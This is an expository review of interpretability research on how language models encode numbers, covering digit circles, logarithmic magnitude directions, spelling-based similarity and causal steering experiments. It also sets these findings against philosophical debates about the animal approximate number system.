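In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that eight models from these families had the same 63 strongest frequencies in their number embeddings. The models did not agree in this way on a random sample of other tokens. An improved wave probe could read numbers in ordinary sentences from most layers with over 90 percent accuracy. A probe trained on one layer usually worked on the others, except the first and last. When a number was split into several tokens, a probe could recover the second-to-last token from the hidden state at the last one 99 percent of the time. Accuracy fell quickly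 for earlier tokens and was close to zero for the fifth one back.

This agreement between models could mean that they have all learned the same thing about numbers, or only that they learned from similar text. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every kind of model they examined, including older word embeddings, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. This is probably because round numbers are more common than their neighbors, so the counts rise and fall every ten numbers. A network that had learned only how common each number is would show the same waves.

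Fu and colleagues therefore checked whether a linear probe could tell which numbers share a last digit, scoring it on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect accuracy). Probes scored 85 on a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. They scored about 0 on an LSTM, an older type of network trained on the same text, although the LSTM's wave with a period of 10 was stronger.

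For example, suppose each number's embedding is a single value, equal to its last digit plus B times the rest of the number. If B is 0.01, then 47 is at 7.04, 57 is at 7.05 and 48 is at 8.04, so numbers with the same last digit are close together. If B is 5, then 47 and 52 are both at 27. The wave is equally strong in both cases, because its strength depends only on how far apart the averages for the ten last digits are. Whether a probe can separate the last digits also depends on how widely the numbers that share each digit are scattered.

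Changing the training text had a similar effect. When the researchers replaced every number with a random one, keeping only how common each number was, the waves remained but the transformer's score fell to about 0. Moving sequences of numbers into unrelated texts reduced the score from 85 to 29, so the model learns about last digits partly from the words around the numbers. Even with normal text, the probes identified remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 little better than chance. Networks trained on addition in base 15, however, developed clear codes for remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. The periods come from the notation, since ten has no special role in the numbers themselves.

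### Numerals as strings of characters

A numeral can stand for a quantity, but it can also be part of a phone number, product code or password, where only the digits and their order matter. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then compared the ratings with two measures of distance.

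One was edit distance, the smallest number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one numeral into the other. The distance from 100 to 200 is 1. The other was a psychological measure of numerical distance,

d = 1 − exp(−|ln x − ln y|)

which works out as 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger. It is therefore 0.01 for 99 and 100 but 0.1 for 9 and 10.

On average, the numerical measure alone explained about 61 percent of the variation in the ratings, and edit distance alone explained about 21 percent. Together they explained 73 percent, less than the sum because numbers that are close in size often share digits. When the numerical measure used ordinary differences instead of ratios, the two together explained only 57 percent.

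Labeling the numbers in the prompt as integers or as strings of text shifted the ratings in the expected direction. Even with the integer label, edit distance alone still explained about 16 percent of the variance in the ratings. Marjieh and colleagues also trained two probes on Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states from just before it answered. The numerical distance probe's estimates correlated at 0.92 with numerical distance and 0.39 with edit distance. The edit distance probe separated the two less well, with correlations of 0.65 with edit distance and 0.53 with numerical distance.

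Models can make mistakes because of how numbers are spelled. In one test, a model had to choose which chemical concentration, 685 or 791 parts per million, was closer to a target of 785. Over many such choices, Llama 3.1 8B picked the number spelled more like the target 37 percent of the time, compared with 0.02 percent for GPT-4o. With five-digit numbers, the rates rose to 47 and 0.41 percent. A model can therefore represent numbers with similar spellings as similar and still rarely make this mistake.

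Spelling has an even larger influence in embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of values so that search engines can find similar texts. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 of them on random numbers between −1,000 and 1,000, half of them with five decimal places. In 19 models, similarity followed the text of the numerals more closely than their values. In both of the models examined in most detail, 2.5 meters was more similar to 7.5 meters than to 3 meters. On average, the models correctly ranked two measurements by their closeness to a third 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Larger and newer models were not clearly better.

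Opitz and Michail measured how close two numbers are by subtracting one from the other, which may understate how well the models track size if the models space numbers logarithmically. But logarithmic spacing can't explain why the models place 2.5 closer to 7.5 than to 3, since 3 is nearer on either scale. The researchers also gave more weight to the parts of the embeddings that best predicted physical distance, but this helped only a little. Embedding models learn to place texts with similar meanings together, and few of their training texts may require placing 2.5 meters near 3 meters.

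### Five numbers under three codes

The numbers 9, 10, 11, 99 and 100 show how much these codes differ. On a logarithmic line, they are at 2.20, 2.30, 2.40, 4.60 and 4.61. If the digit circles for units, tens and hundreds are the same size and at right angles to one another, and missing digits count as zeros (9 is 009), then Pythagoras's theorem gives the distance between two numbers from their straight-line distances on the three circles.

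| Pair | Logarithmic line | Digit circles | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 10 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 2 |
| 9 and 11 | 0.20 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 9 and 99 | 2.40 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 9 and 100 | 2.41 | 0.87 | 3 |
| 10 and 11 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 10 and 99 | 2.29 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 10 and 100 | 2.30 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 11 and 99 | 2.20 | 1.66 | 2 |
| 11 and 100 | 2.21 | 1.07 | 2 |
| 99 and 100 | 0.01 | 1.07 | 3 |

The numbers 99 and 100 are by far the closest pair on the logarithmic line, but they are as far apart as any two of these numbers by edit distance, because they share no digits and differ in length. They are a moderate distance apart on the digit circles, because each of the three digits moves by one step. The numbers 9 and 99 are far apart on the line but one edit apart, and they tie for the closest pair on the circles. Only 10 and 11 are close under all three codes.

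Edit distance and digit circles often agree, because both make numbers with shared digits similar. In the chemical example, 785 and 685 differ by one step on the hundreds circle, while 785 and 791 differ by one step on the tens circle and four on the units circle. A model that compared numbers by their digit circles would therefore wrongly treat 785 as closer to 685 than to 791, as would a model that compared their spelling. The two codes disagree when a digit changes place, as with 10 and 100. They also disagree about 200 and 700, which are one edit apart but on opposite sides of the hundreds circle. Similarity ratings for pairs like these could show which code better explains the string-like similarity that Marjieh and colleagues found.

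### How one hidden state can contain several codes

A hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 values. A number line needs only one direction in that space and a circle needs only two, so the hidden state has room for several codes at once. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe such a combination in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They model the hidden state for a number a as a mixture of nine quantities: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. With a single circle, the points would form a helix, going round as the number increases. Using four circles extends the same idea to more dimensions.

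In GPT-J, the directions for the different waves are mostly at right angles to one another, so a probe can read the last digit from one pair of directions without interference from the rest, while another probe reads the rough size from the line. Hu and colleagues found a similar separation in the mathematical version of Qwen2.5, where the direction separating odd from even numbers was at 88.8 degrees to the magnitude direction. The direction for primes was at only 68.8 degrees to it. This makes sense for the numbers from 1 to 9, because the odd and even numbers both average 5, while the primes average 4.25 and the composites 6.75.

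The overall similarity between hidden states depends on how large each part of them is. Suppose a hidden state consists of the logarithmic line and the digit circles from the example above, at right angles to each other. If the line keeps the scale in the table, 99 is closer to 100 than to 9, at distances of 1.07 and 2.48. If the line shrinks to a fifth of that length, 99 is closer to 9, at a distance of 0.78, than to 100, which is still 1.07 away. Both versions contain the same information, and without noise, separate probes could read the size and the digits perfectly from either. But a researcher who compared overall distances would report a number line in the first and a string-like code in the second.

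The disagreement over spacing has a similar explanation. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's first principal component is roughly linear from 0 to 99. When they included numbers up to 360, the component broke sharply at 100, where numerals gain a third digit. AlQuabeh and colleagues studied a much wider range, using hidden states from a different token and mostly from other models. Even within a single model, the hidden states for successive numbers may follow a curve, in which case their positions can be evenly spaced along one direction and compressed along another.

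Levy and Geva likewise allow that digit circles may coexist with other codes for the same number. But no single study has demonstrated all of these codes in the same hidden state. The evidence comes from different models, layers and tokens, mostly from small models with public weights. Researchers need causal interventions to find out which of these codes a model uses.

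## Which number encodings a language model uses

Experiments that change a language model's hidden states suggest that the number encoding it uses depends on the task. One model picks the larger of two numerals by their positions along single directions in its hidden states. Others add numbers partly with encodings of the last digit. Another tracks its place in a line of text with a curved encoding of the number of characters.

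### Use and error

The rings of a tree carry information about past rainfall, but the tree doesn't use that information. Many philosophers therefore think that carrying information isn't enough to make something a representation. In Nicholas Shea's 2018 account, part of a system represents something if it carries information about that thing and this information helps explain how the system performs a task it has evolved or learned to perform.

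Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on this and similar accounts to set out three conditions for language models:

- Information: the hidden states carry information about a property, such as the size of a number. A successful probe is enough to show this.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: a hidden state can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

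Harding treats these as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition, and proposes an experiment for each of the last two. To test for use, researchers remove the information about one property from a hidden state and leave the rest unchanged. If the model uses that information, its answers should get worse on tasks that require it. For example, a model that has lost information about size should start guessing which of two numbers is larger, but it should not make grammatical mistakes. In practice, it is hard to remove one kind of information from a hidden state without disturbing the others, so Harding suggests comparing the effect with that of equally large random changes to the hidden state.

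Researchers test for misrepresentation by correcting the hidden state on a question that the model gets wrong. Suppose a model answers that 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580, and probes place 5.7 × 10² at about 600. If moving the hidden state to the position for 570 fixes the answer, the model made the mistake because it misrepresented the size of 5.7 × 10².

*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions much like the first two but drops the misrepresentation condition, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. This makes little difference to the experiments, because if a model uses a hidden state to judge size, giving that state the wrong value should produce wrong answers.

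### Comparisons that a probe gets right and the model gets wrong

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models compared two numerals in the same notation perfectly but did worse when the notations differed. The researchers gave each model one worked example and then 1,600 test questions. They also trained a linear probe to tell from the hidden state at the end of the question which number was larger. The table gives the results for five of the seven open models and for GPT-4.1, whose hidden states are not public. The last column shows the models' accuracy after extra training on 8,000 such questions.

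| Model | Model's answers | Probe | Answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8 percent | 98.4 percent | 94.4 percent |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0 percent | 96.4 percent | 95.7 percent |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4 percent | 93.5 percent | 87.8 percent |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1 percent | 94.8 percent | 96.4 percent |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0 percent | 98.9 percent | 96.2 percent |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.2 percent | not available | not available |

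Other probes recovered the size of each number. In Mistral 7B, their median error was about 2.3 percent on the test questions and 19 percent on numbers in scientific papers.

The probe's high scores don't prove that the models had compared the numbers. If a hidden state contains the logarithms of both numbers along separate directions, a linear probe can do the comparison itself by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign of the result. Yuchi and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation for four of the seven open models. In those four, a probe trained only to identify the larger number did much better on close pairs than a probe trained to predict the ratio. Presumably these models had already done the comparison, and the probe detected the result.

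The models' low scores are partly due to the prompt. Llama 2 always chose the number in the same position as the correct answer in the worked example. Swapping the two numbers in the example made it switch to the other position. Mistral had a weaker form of the same bias. Using five examples whose answers alternated between the two positions removed most of this bias and improved every model's score. The small models still did no better than guessing when the numbers differed by less than about 7 percent.

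Extra training raised the average score of the seven open models from 57 to 92 percent. When Yuchi and colleagues also trained the hidden states to support the probe, the average reached 95 percent, although Llama 3.1 got slightly worse. They conclude that better internal representations lead to better answers. That is plausible, but the training could also have changed how later layers use the hidden states. As they acknowledge, they never altered a hidden state while a model was answering, so their study doesn't show that the models use the information the probe detects.

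### Weber's law in hidden states and in answers

In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) compared the layout of hidden states with the models' answers, then tested whether changing the hidden states changed the answers. He put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into simple sentences and measured the distance between the hidden states for each pair of numbers.

In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, logarithmic spacing fit the distances between the models' representations of numbers better than even spacing did in all 16 layers of each model's upper half. The same was true for durations from one second to one year and for physical distances from one meter to 1,000 kilometers. Correlations with logarithmic spacing ranged from 0.68 to 0.96. Qwen 2.5 7B, which Cacioli tested only on numbers, showed the same pattern throughout its upper half. The number of digits can make a code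 look logarithmic when it isn't, but it accounted for only 8 to 15 percent of the variation in distances between representations, compared with 55 to 63 percent for the logarithm of the number.

Cacioli suggests that the spacing comes from how often numbers appear in text. If the frequency of a number n is proportional to 1/n, the numbers from 10 to 20 appear about as often in total as those from 100 to 200. A system that gives equal space to equally common ranges will give every doubling the same space, which produces a logarithmic scale. In a sample of web text, Cacioli found that frequency was proportional to n^-0.77. Under the same rule, positions would grow as n^0.23, which is strongly compressed but less so than the almost purely logarithmic spacing in the models. Frequency could be part of the explanation, but nobody has tested it by training models on text with different number frequencies.

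Cacioli tested the models' behavior by asking them to compare quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama was right 78.5 percent of the time, Mistral 74.8 percent and Qwen 83.9 percent. Their Weber fractions were 0.20, 0.53 and 0.18, respectively. Llama's and Qwen's are within the usual human range, but the estimates are very uncertain, with 95 percent intervals of 0.04 to 0.36 for Llama and 0.04 to 1.53 for Qwen. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the difference between the numbers than on their ratio.

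Llama's Weber fraction (w) also makes it look more like a person than its answers do. Llama was right 75 percent of the time when one number was 1.05 times the other, and 89 percent when it was 3 times the other. In the standard model of noisy estimates, an observer with a w of 0.2 would be right about 57 percent of the time in the first case and 99.9 percent in the second. Matching Llama's scores would require a w of about 0.05 for the close pairs and 0.5 for the distant ones. Llama's accuracy does improve with the ratio, but most of its mistakes probably come from something other than noisy estimates, such as trouble converting phrases like "three dozen" into numbers.

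Mistral scored only 50 percent when comparing ordinary numerals, because it kept choosing the same option. Cacioli takes this as a sign that the model can't use its number code to answer. But in the steering experiment described below, the models scored 97.6 and 99.4 percent on numeral comparisons without steering, so the failure seems to depend on how the question is asked.

Llama and Mistral both did no better than chance when comparing durations or distances, even though their hidden states were spaced logarithmically. This may mean that the models don't use the information in that spacing, or only that they failed to convert units. The questions mixed units, and the hidden states for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" were less alike than those for different durations in the same unit. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test with a single unit if this happened, but did not.

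### Steering the magnitude direction

In his most direct test of whether models use their magnitude encodings, Cacioli shifted hidden states along a magnitude direction while the models compared quantities, and measured how much the probability of each answer changed. He made the same shifts along ten random directions for comparison. At layer 5 of Llama's 32, shifts along the magnitude direction had about 4.1 times the effect of random ones, and larger shifts had larger effects. At layer 23, where the logarithmic spacing was clearest, they had only 1.2 times the effect. Cacioli concludes that the layers with the clearest number line are not the ones the model uses to compare numbers.

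The evidence for this is weak. Even at layer 5, the average change in probability was only 2.8 percentage points. In Mistral, the contrast between layers was much smaller, with ratios of 2.9 at layer 13 and 2.3 at layer 22. The direction is also uncertain. Cacioli found it by fitting 26 numbers in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where a great many directions fit perfectly, so the model may use a different one. However, Cacioli did check that the main direction of variation among the hidden states also followed the logarithm of the number. Finally, a model may use magnitude at layer 23 in a way that a shift along one straight line doesn't affect.

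Alternatively, layer 23 may be too late to intervene. Once a model has compared two numbers and stored the result at a later token, changing the encoded size of one of them should have little effect. To check this, researchers would need to trace the comparison from layer to layer.

### How Qwen picks the larger number

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) traced how Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, finds the larger of two numbers. After seeing one example, the model answered correctly for every pair of different two-digit numbers. An observer with a Weber fraction (w) of 0.2 would be right only about 51 percent of the time when comparing 98 and 99.

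The main technique was to copy part of a hidden state from one question into another. For example, the researchers ran the model on 99 and 61, and then on 12 and 61. During the second run, they changed the position of the hidden state for 12 after layer 13 along one direction to match the position of 99 in the first run. The model then answered "12" instead of "61". It treated the first number as the larger one, but still wrote the number that was in the question. This worked in 94 percent of 400 such tests.

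From these and similar tests, Hindupur and colleagues describe the comparison as follows.

1. By layer 13, the size of each number determines a position along a single direction in its own hidden state.
2. In layer 14, one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, copies the size of the first number to the hidden state of the second. It puts this size along a direction nearly at right angles to the one for the second number.
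3. The two sizes are now coordinates in a plane, and a straight line separates the cases where the first number is larger from those where the second is.
4. Some units in layer 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges, and units in layer 15 combine the results into a signal for which number is larger.
5. The model uses this signal to decide which number to write.

Freezing 12 of the units in layers 14 and 15 greatly weakened the effect of changing positions in the plane. With three numbers, the model seems to extend the method by marking at the second number, and again at the third, whether that number is the largest so far. The evidence for this is weaker, because changing the sizes shifted the model's scores for the possible answers but rarely changed its answer.

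Replacing a whole hidden state, instead of changing it along one direction, helps separate the code for size from the code for digits. In one test, Qwen was given the numbers 55 and 33, and the researchers replaced the hidden state at the end of 33 with the one at the end of 70. Qwen answered "30". It reads numbers one digit at a time, so the new hidden state carried both the size of 70 and its last digit, 0. The size made Qwen choose the second number, and the digit made it write 30 instead of 33. When the researchers changed only the size direction, Qwen usually wrote the chosen number correctly. So it appears to use a magnitude code to choose the number and a digit code to write it.

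Intervening on the size direction alone worked 94 percent of the time, but replacing the whole hidden state at the end of the first number, which includes that direction, almost never changed the answer in the expected way. Something else in the state must have counteracted it. The researchers had found the direction by searching for one that changed the answers, and such a search can find a direction that works through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. The 94 percent result therefore may not show that the model normally uses the size direction. The evidence that it uses the plane in layer 14 is stronger. When the first number changed, copying the plane's two coordinates worked 81 percent of the time, close to the 83 percent for copying the whole hidden state after that layer.

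The two numbers in these tests also always had different first digits and differed by at least 10, so the model might still use digit codes for closer pairs such as 98 and 99. The tests show only that changing the magnitude directions is enough to change the answer. If researchers removed those directions, the model might reach the same answer another way.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Cacioli reports that language models encode numbers logarithmically but apparently don't use the layers where this code is clearest, while Hindupur and colleagues report that models use linear codes to compare numbers. The disagreement is mostly verbal, because Hindupur and colleagues, like Zhu and colleagues, call a code linear if it lies along a single direction, and they also fit the positions along that direction with a logarithm. Evenly spaced positions would work just as well for picking the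 larger number, because taking logarithms doesn't change which number is larger.

Their results about layers are also compatible. Qwen compares the numbers around layers 14 and 15 of 28, about halfway through. Layer 23 of Llama is almost three-quarters of the way through, so if Llama compares numbers at a similar relative depth, changing a number there would be too late to affect the comparison. Cacioli didn't steer Qwen or the middle layers of Llama.

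The sizes of the effects are harder to reconcile. Hindupur and colleagues changed almost every answer, using plain numerals and a direction chosen for its effect on the answers. Cacioli moved probabilities by less than three points, using mixed formats and a direction that only had to predict size. These differences in method may explain the gap. Repeating Hindupur and colleagues' experiment on the middle layers of Llama and Mistral would show whether those models compare numbers as Qwen does. Until then, the evidence better supports the claim that at least one model uses a magnitude direction than the claim that models in general don't use their clearest number lines.

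### Two paths to 36 + 59

A magnitude direction isn't enough to add 36 and 59 unless it is extremely precise. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two paths at once. They traced these paths by replacing parts of the model with an approximate copy made of features, which are units that tend to respond to something a person can recognize, such as a number ending in 9.

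One path is approximate. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path deals only with last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 lead to a feature that works like an entry in a table of one-digit sums, which leads to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer.

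The approximate path has to be within about 5 of the true sum, or the model will pick the wrong number ending in 5. A person's ANS would usually be too noisy for this. With a w of 0.2, independent estimates of 36 and 59 would add up to within 5 of 95 only about 28 percent of the time. To reach 99 percent, w would have to be below 0.03. So the model's approximate path is far more precise than human estimation.

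Lindsey and colleagues tested the last-digit path in a different setting. When the model completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it can work out the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is active there too. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is strong evidence that the model uses the feature, because only the last digit changed, and it changed to 8, the last digit of 9 + 9. The model also uses such features to compute intermediate results, such as when it adds 4 and 5 before multiplying by 3.

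When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The tracing showed no sign of that method. A model's description of its arithmetic may just repeat how people explain addition. However, Lindsey and colleagues say that the tracing gives satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the copy doesn't reproduce the original model perfectly.

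A model could add last digits without a table by adding angles on a digit circle. The digit 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, and 180 degrees is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that three mid-sized models add in this way, by combining the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum. They found that altering the helix affects addition and subtraction, so the curved part of the code matters for those tasks, unlike for comparison in Qwen.

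*A geometric calculator*, by the AI research company Goodfire, describes similar sums on circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which a model appears to use for questions about months. For 6 + 8, the circles with periods of 5 and 10 both give 4. These circles determine only the last digit of the answer, so the model needs something else, such as a rough magnitude, to tell 14 from 4. Goodfire could change the model's answers by steering all the circles at once, but it made the circles many times larger than they naturally are, so the result is weaker evidence about how the model normally works.

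### Counting characters in a line

To predict the next token in text with a fixed maximum line length, a model has to predict where each line will end. It receives tokens instead of characters, so it has to learn how long each token is and add up the lengths. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

They found that the number of characters so far determines a position on a curve that winds through a few dimensions of the hidden state. The curve leaves more room between neighboring counts than a straight line of the same overall extent would. Different features respond to different stretches of the curve, much as different place cells in an animal's brain fire when the animal is in different places. Attention heads then rotate the curve to estimate how many characters are left in the line.

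To decide whether to start a new line, the model has to compare the space left with the length of the next word. If a line holds 80 characters and the model has counted 74, six are left, which is too few for a space and an eight-letter word. The model represents its estimates of the two quantities at right angles to each other, so that a straight boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't. Qwen uses the same kind of arrangement in the last step of comparing two numerals. The two studies agree on how a model can make the final comparison, and differ mainly on whether it uses a curved code before that step.

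Features for larger counts respond to a wider range of counts, as number neurons in monkeys do. This resembles Weber's law, which requires the range to grow in proportion to the count, but widening alone doesn't show that. Several features with wide, overlapping ranges can together give a precise count, so the model's count need not become less accurate as the line gets longer.

Gurnee and colleagues confirmed with causal interventions that the model uses this code. They also found "visual illusions", character sequences that disrupt the model's count and its estimate of where the line should end. These are good evidence of misrepresentation in Harding's sense, because the text itself causes the error, without anyone altering a hidden state.

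*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes a small network, trained only to predict line breaks, that came to use an ordered code for the character count. Early in training, removing the part of the hidden state that would later hold the count had no effect. As the code formed, the network began to predict line breaks accurately, and removing that part began to have an effect.

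Whether the model is tracking the number of characters or the length of the text is less clear. When every character has the same width, the two always vary together. Text containing Chinese characters, which many computer terminals display at twice the width of Latin letters, could help distinguish them. If lines ended at a fixed width and the model counted each Chinese character as two, its encoding would be tracking length.

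## Which arguments about animals carry over to language models

The question of whether Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line or the line's length is much like the one skeptics ask about infants and dots. Other arguments about the ANS change more for language models, mainly because a model usually reads numbers that somebody has already written down. This removes some of the old confounds, adds new ones, and may give models a way of referring to numbers that infants and animals don't have.

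### Confounds in numerals

The number of dots can't change unless their total area or average size changes too. The confounds are weaker for written numerals. Larger numbers tend to have more digits and to appear less often in text, and numbers that are close together tend to share digits. An experimenter can choose numerals that avoid each of these patterns. For example, 100 and 900 are equally long, and 1,000 is probably more common than 983. The same numeral can even represent different numbers, since "100" means 16 in base 4 and 64 in base 8. The prompt still has to specify the base, but that difference between prompts needn't grow with the number, as total area does when dots stay the same size.

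Cacioli applied several such controls to language models. Besides digit count, he tested whether token frequency explains the logarithmic spacing. He matched his 26 numbers with 26 nouns that had about the same probability in the model, and measured the distances between the nouns' hidden states. These distances correlated with differences in the nouns' meanings (0.41 to 0.66) but hardly with differences in their frequency (0.04 to 0.17). Tokenization doesn't explain the spacing either. Llama 3 has single tokens for 25 of the 26 numbers and Mistral splits them all, but both models space them logarithmically.

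Frequency could still explain why training produces this spacing, as Cacioli himself suggests, without being what the code represents. Similarly, evolution may have shaped the ANS around the group sizes that animals often met, but that would not make its estimates represent how common those sizes were.

Interventions on a language model's hidden states can change its answer without changing the prompt, a control that no display of dots provides. Hindupur and colleagues changed Qwen's answer by moving the hidden state for 12 to the position of 99 along one direction. The prompt still contained "12", with the same spelling, length and frequency. Nobody can alter a monkey's estimate of 12 dots with comparable precision.

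This rules out confounds in the prompt but not in the direction. The two numbers in each of those comparisons had different first digits, so a direction that tracked only the tens digit could have passed the test. Swapping the positions of 51 and 58, which share a first digit, and of 99 and 101, which differ in length, would help rule this out.

The argument from biased judgments is no stronger for models than for animals. Marjieh and colleagues found that some models choose a chemical concentration because its numeral looks like the target's. This is the textual equivalent of a congruency effect, and it doesn't rule out that number also affects the judgment.

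### Centimeters, meters and separate cues

Clarke and Beck challenged skeptics about the approximate number system (ANS) to specify which cues subjects use and to predict their choices from those cues. Someone has now done this for one kind of judgment by language models.

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven open models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The answer depends on the difference between the logarithms of the numerals plus the difference between the logarithms of the units. In base-10 logarithms, the numerals differ by 1.96 in favor of 110 cm and the units by 2 in favor of 1.2 m, so 1.2 m is larger by a margin of 0.04. A model that computed both differences accurately and added them would always be right. This is like tracking the number of dots by comparing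 their total area with their average area.

The models did well when the margin was large and badly when it was close to zero. Sasaki and colleagues then used regressions based on different information to try to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer. The table gives the share of variation that some of these regressions explained for Qwen3-4B on metric lengths. In the close comparisons, one length was at most about 1.6 times the other.

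| Information in the regression | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| True margin between the two lengths | 69 percent | 2 percent |
| Each length on a common scale | 69 percent | 4 percent |
| Size of the numeral difference and of the unit difference | 71 percent | 6 percent |
| Only which numeral is larger and which unit is larger | 82 percent | 76 percent |

The last row is the most informative. When two lengths are close but their units differ, the larger numeral almost always comes with the smaller unit, so the two cues conflict. The model's preference then depends mostly on which numeral and which unit is larger, and very little on the size of those differences.

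Causal interventions supported this account. Changing the parts of the hidden state that matched the numeral difference and the unit difference altered the answer as predicted more often than changing the parts that matched the two converted lengths, though the latter also did better than chance. However, each test altered up to 1,024 dimensions, whereas Hindupur and colleagues' main test altered a single direction, so these tests show less specifically how the model encodes the quantities. Sasaki and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out other mechanisms.

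The skeptics' kind of theory has better support for models comparing lengths and masses than for infants comparing dots. But this theory is about lengths and masses, and it assumes that the model can compare numbers, because one of its two cues is which numeral stands for the larger number.

### What a numeral counts

Clarke and Beck's best evidence that the ANS represents number is the effect of joining dots with lines, because it suggests that estimates depend on how a scene divides into items. They did not apply this argument to language models, and it gives little support to the view that a model's magnitude direction represents number. A numeral in text may not be a count, as in "bus 47" or "47 degrees". When it is a count, the writer has already chosen the items, so a model can read "four suits" or "52 cards" without having to divide the deck itself.

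To test for the second-order character of number, researchers would need text in which the model has to pick out which items to count. The phrase "a cat, two owls and a dog" mentions four animals of three kinds. After reading it, a model could be asked either how many animals or how many kinds there are. If its hidden state at the end of the question lay near the position for the numeral 4 when asked about animals and near the position for 3 when asked about kinds, along the same direction, that direction would respond to which items are being counted. If moving the hidden state along that direction also changed the answer, the model would be using that direction to answer.

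Character counting is the closest match to the ANS, because the text contains no numeral that gives the answer. The total also depends on what is being counted. "The cat sat on the mat" has 22 characters, including spaces, but six words. Researchers could give the model text in which every line ends after a fixed number of words. If the curve that normally follows characters followed words instead, it would look like a general code for the number of items so far. If the model used a different code for words, the original one would be specific to characters or to length.

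Joined dots have a rough equivalent in text. A computer can store "é" either as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent, and both usually look the same on the screen. A model that counted stored characters would move one step further along its curve for the second version, while a model that tracked width or counted letters as a reader sees them would not. Because this test can't distinguish the last two, it works best together with the one that uses wide Chinese characters. A failure wouldn't mean much if the model had rarely seen accents stored separately.

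### "5 apples", "5 kg" and "5 minutes"

Gross and colleagues argue that animals represent pure magnitudes, but we still lack evidence that animals use the same representations for collections as for weights and durations. Researchers can look for shared representations directly in a language model, and finding them would seem to favor the pure-magnitude interpretation.

Researchers testing for a shared code for counts and measurements need to look at the word after the numeral, or later. The language models discussed here mostly read from left to right, so the hidden state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "I need 5 apples" and "I need 5 kg", the hidden state at "5" is the same, because the next word can't yet affect it. A shared code at that point is guaranteed, so it is not evidence for anything. In Sasaki and colleagues' experiments, interventions had the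 strongest effects at the end of the second unit.

A shared code at the later word could have two explanations. The model might represent an amount in general, as the theory of pure magnitudes requires, or it might encode "5" in one part of the hidden state and "apples" or "kg" in another. Sasaki and colleagues' results suggest something like the second arrangement for lengths and masses. The shared part could then represent a number, since 5 measures the weight in kilograms just as it counts the apples. It could equally represent the five-to-one ratio between an amount and its unit. So a shared code for the numeral would be evidence against the view that the code represents something that applies only to collections, but it wouldn't favor pure magnitudes over rational or real numbers.

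Better evidence would be a code that gave equal amounts the same position whatever the unit. Cacioli's finding that "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" have rather different hidden states seems to count against such a code, but doesn't rule it out. He compared whole hidden states, which also contain information about the words "seconds" and "minutes", so the two phrases could still share a position along a single direction.

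In a more direct test, researchers would have the model compare groups of apples and find a direction at the word "apples" that controls which group it calls larger. They would then copy positions along that direction into comparisons of eggs, people, weights and durations. If this changed the model's answers about eggs and people but not about weights and durations, the code would be specific to collections, which would favor number. If it changed the answers in every case, including pairs like 120 seconds and 2 minutes, the code would apply to any kind of quantity, as the word "half" does. Sasaki and colleagues tested only lengths and masses, so their study doesn't show which result to expect.

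### An exact model with an inexact direction

The argument from imprecision depends on the ANS being insensitive to the exactness of natural numbers, but a language model as a whole is sensitive to it. In Cacioli's 2026 tests, Llama 3 8B picked the larger of two written numerals 99.9 percent of the time, and other experiments show that models encode individual digits. By Núñez's standard, which requires exactness and symbols, a language model is a better candidate for representing number than an infant is. He might accept this result, because he thinks exact number is a product of culture, and models learn from text that is also a product of culture.

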